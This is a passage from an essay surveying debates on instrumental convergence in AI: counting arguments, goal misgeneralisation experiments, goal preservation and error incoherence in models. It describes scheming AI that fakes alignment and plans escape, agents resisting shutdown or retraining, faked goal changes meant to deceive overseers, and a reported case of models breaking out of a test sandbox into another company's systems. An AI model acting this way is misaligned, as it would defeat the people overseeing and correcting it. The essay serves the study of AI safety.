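The key collector suggests one way accidental goals might converge. Keys were only a means to an end in training, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of the same game, describes the substitute goal as one that rewards keys for their own sake. If money, access or staying in operation helped a system with most of its training tasks, it might come to value them in the same way and pursue them even when they served no further purpose. This would be a kind of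 convergence, but in final goals, and the theorems about means would not be needed to explain it.

Faults that cluster can be easier to fix than scattered ones. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) trained agents to gather apples while monsters chased them, with shields available for protection. Agents trained only on 25-step games kept collecting shields when they should have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had met situations with no monsters left, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. Thorstad argues that misgeneralisation narrows in this way as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. This is plausible where developers can supply the missing situations, but it is harder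 to see how they could realistically train a system on situations in which it has the chance to take over the world.

### Counting only the goals that fit the training

Turner and colleagues counted every rearrangement of an agent's rewards equally, however hard it would have been for the agent to acquire. Thorstad illustrates the problem by imagining an old lady who needs help crossing the road. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a man who thinks robbery mildly good and helping old ladies terrible. A few people may be like that, but he was never close to being one of them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him noticeably more likely to commit a crime.

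Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already tried to account for training when counting possible goals. They consider only *training-compatible* goals, meaning those for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In CoinRun, this set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". They then assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal in the set.

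Suppose the agent later reaches a new place, where it can either shut down or carry on to other places it has never seen. Training didn't determine the rewards of any of these places, so swapping them produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If shutting down gives a one-time reward of 10 and staying in place *A* gives 0.5 per step, then with a discount rate of 0.9, staying in *A* forever is worth ten times the reward per step, or 5, so the agent shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.5 and staying in *A* forever is worth 100, so the agent carries on.

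If the agent is patient enough, each goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart that favours avoiding it for every place the agent could keep returning to. With *n* such places, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, so nine places give at least nine in ten. Part of this result comes from the set-up, because the agent here receives the reward for shutdown only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model a shut-down agent went on collecting its reward.

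Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, and that no situation from training can be reached from the new one. They ask for work that relaxes these simplifying assumptions. Clark thinks the proof replaces one idealisation with another. Turner and colleagues assumed that agents act optimally, while Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks evenly among the goals it allows.

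That last assumption is the weak point. In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks what you would do if you came across somebody's unattended albino snake. You have probably never faced this situation, so on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption we could not use your experience to predict whether you would steal the snake. But you have learned what theft is, and somebody who wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, and that a system could similarly learn that it should honour shutdown requests.

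Krakovna and Kramar's example, CoinRun, supports Thorstad's objection. If each agent's values for unfamiliar levels had been drawn evenly from everything that fitted its training, the agents would have gone in different directions. Instead, they ran to the right. What they had learned carried over to new levels, as Thorstad says it does, but it was the wrong thing. His objection therefore defeats the even draw, though a system can still generalise smoothly from a mistake. Thorstad himself accepts a more modest worry, that current training may include too few shutdown requests and too few catastrophic risks for systems to learn the right lesson.

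### Whether counting is evidence at all

A broader dispute began with a 2024 essay about *scheming*, which is when an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to escape and gain power. Carlsmith had earlier made a counting argument for expecting scheming. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, it has a reason to behave well in training. A system that isn't scheming needs much more specific goals to earn the same reward. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

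Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalised to new problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers for nearly all the other pairs, so someone who counted functions would expect the network to fail on new problems.

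Ordinary training can find a good solution even when bad ones are nearby. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks were close to the ones that ordinary training finds, but they scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training passed through a region full of these bad solutions and still reached 98.5 per cent.

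Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities, which is why splitting each harmless goal into ten versions changed the odds earlier. They also doubt that an AI contains a separate goal for training to fill in at random. In their view, describing an AI's goal is a way of summarising its behaviour, and its training examples are the best guide to that behaviour. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

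Readers of the essay replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network's parameters instead. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so this count predicts that networks will generalise. One reader argued that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a program has ten bits for describing its goal. Only one of the 1,024 possible values describes the goal we want, but a program that takes its goal from whatever the bits contain works with all of them. The second program has a shorter specification *because* there are more versions of it.

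A critic of this reply asked what the counting then added to the argument. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the answer is close to 0.6. Once some possibilities are much more probable than others, the number of improbable ones matters little. The critic also pointed out that agents trained with a randomly placed coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels learned to look for the coin, although astronomically many strange goals would have fitted those levels as well.

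The defenders' best answer is that a schemer, which understands it is in training and already wants something else, will give the right answers whatever its goal is. More varied training then rules out very few goals, because all of them are compatible with good behaviour. CoinRun agents can't reason like this, so their good behaviour doesn't show how agents that can reason this way would behave. The same reader conceded that counting arguments provide "negligible evidence" if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons. The disagreement is therefore less about counting than about whether a system would acquire its own goal before training finished shaping what it wants.

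A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, restates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on its edge) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how the chord is chosen, and different methods give different answers. If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4.

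In the discussion below the post, one reader replied that people don't need the exact method, because on almost any way of setting up the space of minds, friendly ones make up a tiny share unless we build in a lot of specific information. The post's author answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce little more than a blob of brain. Yet evolution produces legs all the time. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection process that produces "don't kill us" as reliably. The author thinks counting possible minds gives us some evidence, but less the further the counting method is from how people actually train these systems.

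Counting possible goals would be a reasonable place to start if we knew nothing about how training selects among them, but we know quite a lot. The experiments show that training strongly favours simple goals that earned reward, though these may not be the goals people wanted.

### What keeps the shared means useful

The arguments of Carlsmith, Sharadin, Thorstad and others suggest four conditions under which survival, resources and power remain useful to an agent.

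- **A long horizon.** The agent cares about results far enough ahead for it to gain something and then use it.
- **No point of satiation.** More success, or greater certainty of success, is always worth having.
- **No aversion to the means.** The agent doesn't mind what it would have to do, or what would happen to people as a result.
- **A real opportunity.** The agent is in a position to gain these things at an acceptable cost.

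The first two are properties of the goal itself, while the others depend on what else the agent wants and on its situation. The table applies them to five goals, assuming in each case that the agent wants only what is listed.

| Goal | Long horizon? | No satiation? | No aversion? | Real opportunity? | Are the shared means useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver milk as soon as possible | No | No | Yes | Rarely, since detours cost time | Barely, apart from staying on until the milk arrives |
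| Collect the keys in one maze | No | No | Yes | No, the maze offers nothing else | Only staying in the game |
| Collect as many keys as possible, anywhere and for ever | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can act in the wider world | Yes |
| Earn as much money as possible without deceiving or forcing anyone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly, by honest means |
| Be shut down | No | No | Yes | Varies | Survival is not, and resources help only in reaching shutdown |

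The two rows about keys concern the same objects, but one goal is a harmless quirk and the other gives the agent a reason to use the whole planet to make keys. The difference is how far the agent's interest extends. The milk goal is equally sensitive to its wording. An agent that wanted to deliver milk *every morning for fifty years* would have good reason to acquire a spare van and perhaps its own cows.

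*Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes the last goal in the table, being shut down, as a safety measure. Developers would make shutdown the AI's only final goal and place barriers in its way, which they would remove once it had finished its work. Such an agent has no reason to keep running beyond that point, although it could still want whatever would get it past the barriers early.

An agent with a goal that can be fully satisfied can still be dangerous if it cares about the distant future. The tomato agent gets the highest possible reward by standing still with a bucket on its head. It would be harmless if it cared only about the next minute, but if it cared about the next century, it would have a reason to stop anyone from taking the bucket away, for much the same reason that Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its 32 paperclips.

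Whether an AI would have a real opportunity is also disputed. *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"* (Neyer, 2022) points out that an AI runs on machines that break, and that replacing a processor takes technicians, factories and international trade. Neyer had worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, where it proved very hard to get a robot to reconnect optical cables reliably. An AI that depended on people might look after them to avoid killing itself by accident. In the comments, Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against *suddenly* killing everyone but not against gradually automating everyone's work, and that rulers who needed cheap labour have often resorted to slavery. Neyer largely agreed, and suggested that a dangerous AI would try to control governments first. Dependence on people would therefore mostly change which kind of power is useful to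 an AI.

A short task also doesn't guarantee that a model will use modest means. Nolan reports that two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test in 2026 broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems to look for the answers. Their goal was limited, but they had an unusually good opportunity to pursue it this way.

If accidental goals usually resemble trained ones, they depend partly on which tasks developers choose for training. A system trained on ten-minute jobs will presumably acquire accidental goals that concern only the next ten minutes. But companies want systems that can run projects for months, and an accidental goal that fits such work is much more likely to be long-term.

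### Dangerous plans and the agents that choose them

Some people who expect advanced AI to be disastrous think the focus on goals is misplaced. They consider all the plans that would achieve some feat far beyond present technology, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. They think that if we picked one of these plans at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the difficulty of the task, regardless of what the agent wants or how it came to want it.

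If that were right, the evidence about accidents in training would matter much less, because even an ordinary goal would become lethal if it were difficult enough to achieve. But the claim is about most *plans* for achieving one goal, whereas instrumental convergence is about most *goals*, so one could be true without the other.

Critics replied in 2026 that drawing a plan at random, and favouring short ones, already assumes something about how the agent makes decisions. The world determines which plans are possible and how likely each is to work, but which one the agent chooses depends on its psychology, in the broad sense of whatever determines what it does next. Suppose that the best dangerous plan has a 95 per cent chance of success and the best safe plan an 80 per cent chance. An agent that cares only about success will take the dangerous plan, while an agent that objects to killing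 people will accept the lower chance of success and take the safe one. The danger would lie entirely in the task only if no safe plan existed.

Defenders can answer that psychology may still make little practical difference. Someone who slides a door shut between two equal containers of gas will almost never trap 55 per cent of the particles on one side. A fast enough door guided by sensors could do it in principle, but the rarity of such uneven splits is still a good explanation of why people fail. Safe plans for very ambitious tasks might be equally rare, although nobody has shown that they are.

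Real systems also don't search through plans in the way assumed in the argument. Belrose and Pope describe a hypothetical hospital program that asks a language model for many treatment plans and picks the one that a second model rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argue that making the program search through more plans would not lead it to blackmail the hospital's managers, but would more likely turn up a plan that merely scores well, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate.

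Leike and colleagues tested how much the training method matters in another of their small worlds. An agent had to reach a goal through a corridor where it had a 50 per cent chance of being stopped for the rest of the game. It could prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disabled the interruption. Agents trained with two methods, A2C and Rainbow, had the same reward and the same possible plans. The A2C agents learned to press the button. The agents trained with Rainbow, a method that learns the best route assuming nothing forces the agent off it, ignored the interruptions.

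## Whether an agent would protect a goal it acquired by accident

Langosco and colleagues could correct their CoinRun agents by changing the training levels, because the agents didn't understand training and couldn't resist it. A more capable system might realise that retraining would replace its goal and try to prevent that. If agents generally protect their goals, a goal acquired by accident becomes permanent once the system can resist correction. If they don't, their goals can keep changing after training, and systems that started out alike may drift apart.

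Suppose a developer releases 100 copies of a model that all have the same accidental goal. If every copy guards that goal, all 100 will still have it in five years, but if each has a 1 per cent chance per month of losing it, only about 55 will. Protection can also be good, since an agent with a good goal would guard it just as firmly.

### The argument for keeping a goal

Goal preservation is on Bostrom's list of convergent means. The argument for it has four premises:

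1. The agent's final goal depends on what happens later, including what the agent itself does.
2. The agent will do more for this goal later if it still has it.
3. The agent judges its options, including changes to itself, by the goal it has now.
4. Changing the goal would not bring some other benefit large enough to make up for the loss.

If all four are true, the agent does better by keeping its goal.

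In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström defends the third premise. He imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether it should care about preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. If it would make a million paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it keeps its goal. It may fully understand that ecosystems would benefit from the switch, but that doesn't affect the comparison.

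The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine which switched for that reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This reply makes the argument harder to test, because anyone who sees a machine change its goal can conclude that it had a different goal all along. It also means the exact form of an accidental goal matters. A system that had learned to make paperclips "until something worthier comes along" would protect that whole goal, but people could still persuade it to stop making paperclips.

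*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger version of the argument, in which a pure maximiser that can predict the effects of its actions will *never* choose one that alters its utility function. This version is too strong because the fourth premise is sometimes false. Gallow gives the example of an agent that has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes its desire to wanting only to press the right one as many times as possible, and pressing the right button changes it back. If the agent always presses the button it currently wants to press, it will alternate, and five of its first ten presses will be on the left. To keep its present goal, it would have to avoid the left button, so it would make no left presses at all.

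### Why random agents tend to keep their desires

Gallow nevertheless finds that agents with randomly sampled desires lean towards keeping them. In his example, an agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead it to choose *a*. An agent that cares only about which of the two it gets can't gain by changing. Half of all random agents prefer *a* and lose nothing by changing, while the other half prefer *b* and would lose.

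An agent might also care about whether its desires change. It then has three possibilities to compare: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. Changing is best only if the third possibility is better than both of the others. Gallow concludes that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep its desires. If we add to his set-up the assumption that the three values come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so keeping is best two times in three.

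The arithmetic is the same as in Gallow's prize game, because an agent that changes its desires leaves its later choices to an agent with different desires. It is therefore more likely to favour keeping control of those choices than giving it up. An agent that will get *a* whatever it does is equally likely to favour keeping or changing its desires. An agent that cares mainly about outcomes has little reason to resist a change that would rarely alter its choices, so its goals could still drift in small steps.

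Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But he claims only that an agent is more likely to preserve its desires than to change them in "a great many decisions", because he has no way to say how common each kind of decision is. He accepts that an agent with this tendency may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires. He doesn't think it follows that the agent would get rid of people, who might be useful to it in other ways.

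### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to an end, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold for agents with almost any ends. They argue that means-rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means required for a goal it still has.

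In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal before she finishes. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires. She stops on the second, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting anything she wants. She doesn't seem to be irrational at any time.

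The natural reply is that Marian went wrong when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one. Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means you need. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent then fails only after it has stopped having the goal. The critic answered that means-rationality requires taking the necessary means, and that for Marian, keeping the goal was one of them.

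Southan and colleagues would presumably call it irrational for Marian to let somebody throw away her only tin of blue paint overnight, although the wall ends up unpainted both then and in the button case. The difference is that she would be disappointed on the second day without the paint, but not without the goal. That would matter to someone whose goal was to avoid disappointment, but Marian's goal was a blue wall.

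In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, readers objected that the argument fits only agents that don't plan ahead. Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips a day and has ten days left. It can carry on, or make today's ten paperclips in a way that also changes its goal to making ten cakes a day from tomorrow. How it scores the future determines whether it has a reason to refuse the change.

| How the agent scores its options | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
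|---|---|---|
| Today only, by its present goal | 10 | 10 |
| All ten days, by its present goal | 100 | 10 |
| Each day, by the goal it will have that day | 100 | 100 |

An agent has a reason to refuse a change to its goal only if it judges the whole future by its present goal. One reader pointed out that an agent that scores each day by that day's goal would do even better by adopting a very easy one. The usual arguments for convergence assume an agent that plans ahead and sticks to one standard, and the timing problem gives no reason to expect such an agent to give up its goal.

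Southan replied that he was claiming only that abandoning a goal isn't *irrational*. He was not predicting what agents will do, and his argument did not depend on any particular utility function. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely and is usually rational. Another reader suspected that the disagreement was really about goals that come without any desire to see them achieved, and Southan said he was writing another paper on that point. He also found it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that lead them to protect their goals, because people have such preferences and current systems seem to. But that is a claim about particular kinds of agent, and the convergence thesis is meant to cover unfamiliar ones too.

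Earlier work on human rationality suggests another answer to the timing problem. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A novelist who takes every afternoon off may make no serious mistake on any one afternoon and still never finish the book. If Tenenbaum is right, we can't show that Marian was rational just by checking each moment separately. Brunero, writing about the same theory, argues that people can also be instrumentally irrational about something they intend to do before they start doing it. This would apply to Marian if she let her goal lapse before she opened the paint.

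The timing problem means that an accidental goal becomes locked in only after a system both wants the wrong thing and judges the distant future by what it wants now. An agent that has learned to collect keys but looks only one step ahead would have no reason to stop anyone from retraining it tomorrow.

### When changing a goal pays

Even an agent that plans ahead may do better by changing its goal if others can see what the goal is. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, give three conditions that are likely to cover most such cases: the agent expects the change to serve its original goal, it cares how others will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its goal.

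Keeping the old goal while behaving as the new one would require can fail. Miller and colleagues show why with a game in which the agent promises to reward a person called Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose the agent gains 50 if she is nice and loses 10 by rewarding her. Once Alice has been nice, the agent gets 50 by breaking its promise and only 40 by keeping it. Alice can work this out, so she isn't nice, and the agent gets nothing. If the agent visibly rewrites itself to hate breaking promises, she trusts it and it gets 40. A reputation for honesty might achieve the same thing, but it is worth less to an agent that can rewrite itself, because such an agent could cheat Alice and then change its goals to win back other people's trust.

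The change can also be complete. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which can read the paperclip maximiser's goal, captures it and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser gives up its goal. Häggström notes that this works under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory developed partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail.

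In these cases, the agent still judges the change by its present goal, which supports the third premise of the argument for goal preservation, but the cases also show that the fourth can fail. Such changes would limit how long an accidental goal lasts. Miller and colleagues expect an agent with no serious rivals to keep its goal and an agent with a few powerful neighbours to modify it somewhat. Among many evenly matched competitors, they think agents might give up almost everything they originally wanted and converge on nearly the same final goal, the one that best influences the other agents. Competition could therefore make AI systems' goals more alike even if accidents in training had made them different.

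All this depends on others being able to tell what an agent's goals are. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser considers pretending to care about its programmers, but changes its goal for real because they would probably detect the pretence. If people can't tell a real change from a fake one, an agent with an accidental goal has a reason to fake the change and keep the goal.

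### Self-reference and messy motives

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, raises doubts that don't involve bargaining, including one about goals that refer to themselves. For example, an agent whose only final goal was to have no final goals could succeed only by giving that goal up. Training would rarely produce such an odd goal by accident, but it could more plausibly produce a system that wants whatever goals its developers would approve of. That system would have a reason to welcome retraining. Omohundro also allowed for exceptions, writing that "almost all" self-improving systems would protect their utility functions.

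Häggström's other example is people, who have messy motives and often change their goals without being offered anything in return. In his 2021 paper, he suggests that this flexibility may come from confusion. People may not know exactly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out aims until one feels right. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser, by contrast, would know its final goal. The closest human equivalent he can think of is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose.

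If he is right about people, their changes of heart are weak evidence against goal preservation, because someone who discovers what they wanted all along hasn't changed their final goal. But a trained system could be just as confused, and an agent that doesn't know its goal can't reliably tell which changes would preserve it. Häggström himself considers the objections "far from conclusive" but thinks they justify caution about predictions based on the theory.

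### What this means for the other convergent means

The other items on Bostrom's list rest on separate arguments. Thorstad's reconstruction of the argument for self-preservation, for instance, includes nothing about keeping the same goals.

The reasoning behind the timing problem might extend to survival. An agent that lets itself be destroyed has no goals afterwards, so it too never fails to take the means to a goal it has. But almost everyone would say that a woman whose only goal is to deliver a kidney for a transplant acts irrationally if she steps in front of a bus on the way, which is a reason to doubt the reasoning in Marian's case as well. The reasoning doesn't extend to resources or technology, because an agent that throws away its tools still has the goal it needed them for.

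If goals do drift, the other means become less valuable. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its goal, and nothing it builds will serve that goal afterwards. It has about a 35 per cent chance of still having the goal in ten years, so a factory that takes ten years to build is worth about a third as much to it as to an agent with a fixed goal. Drift has the same effect as the discount rate in Turner and colleagues' model, and makes an agent with a long-term goal act more like one with a short-term goal.

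An agent whose goals drift could still be harmful. Each goal may give it a new reason to keep operating and gather resources, and it keeps what it has gathered when the goal changes. An agent that wants keys this year and coins the next can use the same money for both.

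## Faults that leave a system with no stable goal

An agent whose goals drift still has a goal at any given time. Some faults might do more damage and leave a system with conflicting impulses that never form a plan. That would be a bigger problem for the convergence thesis than scattered goals, because the thesis applies only to systems that choose means to reach a goal.

### Minds that maximise nothing

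Every system maximises something, in the sense that we can invent a utility function to fit any behaviour. Omohundro's traveller, which seems to waste money by paying to go from Memphis to Chicago, then to New York and back to Memphis, is maximising utility if it wants to be in Chicago on Monday, New York on Tuesday and Memphis on Wednesday. But a utility function invented this way only records what the system does, so we couldn't use it to predict that the system will want money or try to survive.

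*Against Instrumental Convergence* claims that most possible minds have a utility function only in this empty sense. If we searched for minds that could run a paperclip factory, we would mostly find ones that ran it just well enough to pass our test. With nothing left to do, such a mind might shut down, sit in an empty loop or write bad Harry Potter stories.

One reader replied that "most" means nothing here without a probability distribution over minds, because somebody can always construct a distribution that makes a given claim about random programs true. The essay's author then suggested drawing programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, discarding those that fail a simple test such as classifying some pictures of cats, and picking from the rest. The author doubted that the exact choice of distribution mattered much, but had already conceded in the essay that simple maximisers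 might be the smallest minds that pass. Companies don't find AI systems by drawing programs at random, so this count has the same weakness as the counts of possible schemers.

Another reader argued that convergence doesn't require a utility function, and that it may be enough for a system to work backwards from an imagined future to the steps that lead there. Such a system could work out that power would bring more futures within reach. The author answered that a chess program can plan this way and still consider only chess moves, so its plans will never include drugging its opponent. It might still converge on moves that help in many games, but that would be harmless. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because its plans can involve physical things such as doors and sockets. By the same reasoning, an agent that can send emails, spend money and run code has far more opportunity than a chess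 program to converge on dangerous means.

A trained program will usually learn to seek resources only if doing so earned reward in training. Suppose a random change had made AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, try to get more computing power. This would not have helped it win its simulated games, so training would probably have removed the change. The training procedure maximises a score, but the program it produces need not maximise anything. A reader of this argument pointed out that nobody can guarantee that training never rewards seeking resources. This is more of a concern for an agent that learns by doing office work than for one that learns a board game.

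### Many values instead of one

Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that even highly intelligent minds don't have a single utility function. Natural selection gave animals many separate mechanisms that reject a harmful action before it kills them. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. These mechanisms respond to different things over different periods, and nothing combines their responses into one score. A hungry dieter eats without restraint and remembers the diet afterwards. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful because an impulse that was initially overridden can take over when circumstances change, as fear does when a twig cracks nearby.

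He thinks that language models have absorbed a similar mixture of values from human writing, and that an AI with one overriding goal would face a calculation no physically possible computer could finish. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to list them all, including termites, rust and sunspots, and then work out how the remedies interact. Replacing wood with metal, for example, stops the termites but makes rust more likely.

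This is a good argument about agents that need a perfect plan, but an agent can gather resources without one. People save money for emergencies because they can't list everything that might go wrong. People also have many inconsistent values, yet most of them want to stay alive and have an income. Heylighen attributes human competition for wealth and power to natural selection, which has not shaped AI in the same way. He may be right that human ambition tells us little about AI, but the lack of a single utility function does not by itself prevent an agent from wanting survival and resources.

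### Whether competition produces expected-utility maximisers

If training left a system with a jumble of preferences, competition might still make them coherent, as Omohundro expected. Later writers often supported this with "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent without coherent preferences will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards.

Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. The result people cite most often, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't prove that an agent that breaks an axiom will lose anything. Showing that requires a separate argument with its own assumptions.

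Thornley focuses on the axiom of *completeness*, which requires that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference, she has a gap in her preferences, and nobody can represent her as maximising expected utility.

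She can keep a trader from exploiting her by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Without this rule, she could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has, then swap the album for the egg alone and end up a dollar poorer. Under the rule, she keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and dollar she gave up. The rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that they aren't circular and she knows in advance which trades are coming.

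Some readers thought Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term should also cover results linking the avoidance of self-defeating choices with some form of coherence. They may be right about the term, but those results do not establish Omohundro's conclusion that machines would become expected-utility maximisers.

Competition also leaves people with plenty of inconsistencies. A three-person company board can prefer Lisbon to Madrid, Madrid to Rome and Rome to Lisbon for a new office, by two votes to one each time, even though each member ranks the cities consistently. Companies with such boards survive, presumably because hardly anyone can exploit the cycle. A swindler would find it easier to lie to the board than to exploit its preferences. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock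 market, and calculating expected utilities over detailed descriptions of the world quickly becomes unmanageable. Competition will therefore probably make an AI more consistent where inconsistency often harms it, and may leave its other inconsistencies in place.

An agent with gaps in its preferences could still want resources. The woman in the example would be glad to have enough money for both the egg and the album. But a gap could matter a great deal if it were between having and lacking one of the convergent means. The chess robot locked the door for an average gain of half a win. If it had a gap between playing on and being switched off, such a small gain might not make it prefer playing on, in which case it would have no reason to lock the door.

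### Measuring how models fail

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that the usual stories about misaligned AI assume it will be "supercoherent", whereas people, who seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, are a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour. In a small survey, four people listed 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models, five others ranked these by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

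The survey recorded opinions, and its description of coherence conflated having one fixed aim with not working against oneself. A large company with a hundred successful projects does badly on the first but may do well on the second. Lacking one fixed aim also doesn't guarantee safety. People may be less single-minded than worms, but they are much more dangerous to other animals.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They ran the same model on the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

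error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and *variance* is how much individual runs differ from that average. *Error incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose a model has to repair a program so that it passes ten tests, each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The table shows three possible models.

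| What the model's repairs do | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the same five tests in every run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Pass each test in half of the runs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Pass each test in 90% of the runs | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The last model performs much better than the other two, although its errors are the most incoherent. The measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, regardless of their number. It also compares runs of a single trained model, so it can't show whether separately trained models end up with different goals.

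In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

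### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every model and type of task they measured. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every run, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was unusually high.

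Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone might have produced the pattern. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. Telling a model to reason for longer had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

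Averaging several answers helped more. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, its error incoherence is 80 per cent. Averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error incoherence to 33 per cent. An agent acting in the world can rarely use this method, because most actions, such as sending an email, can't be averaged.

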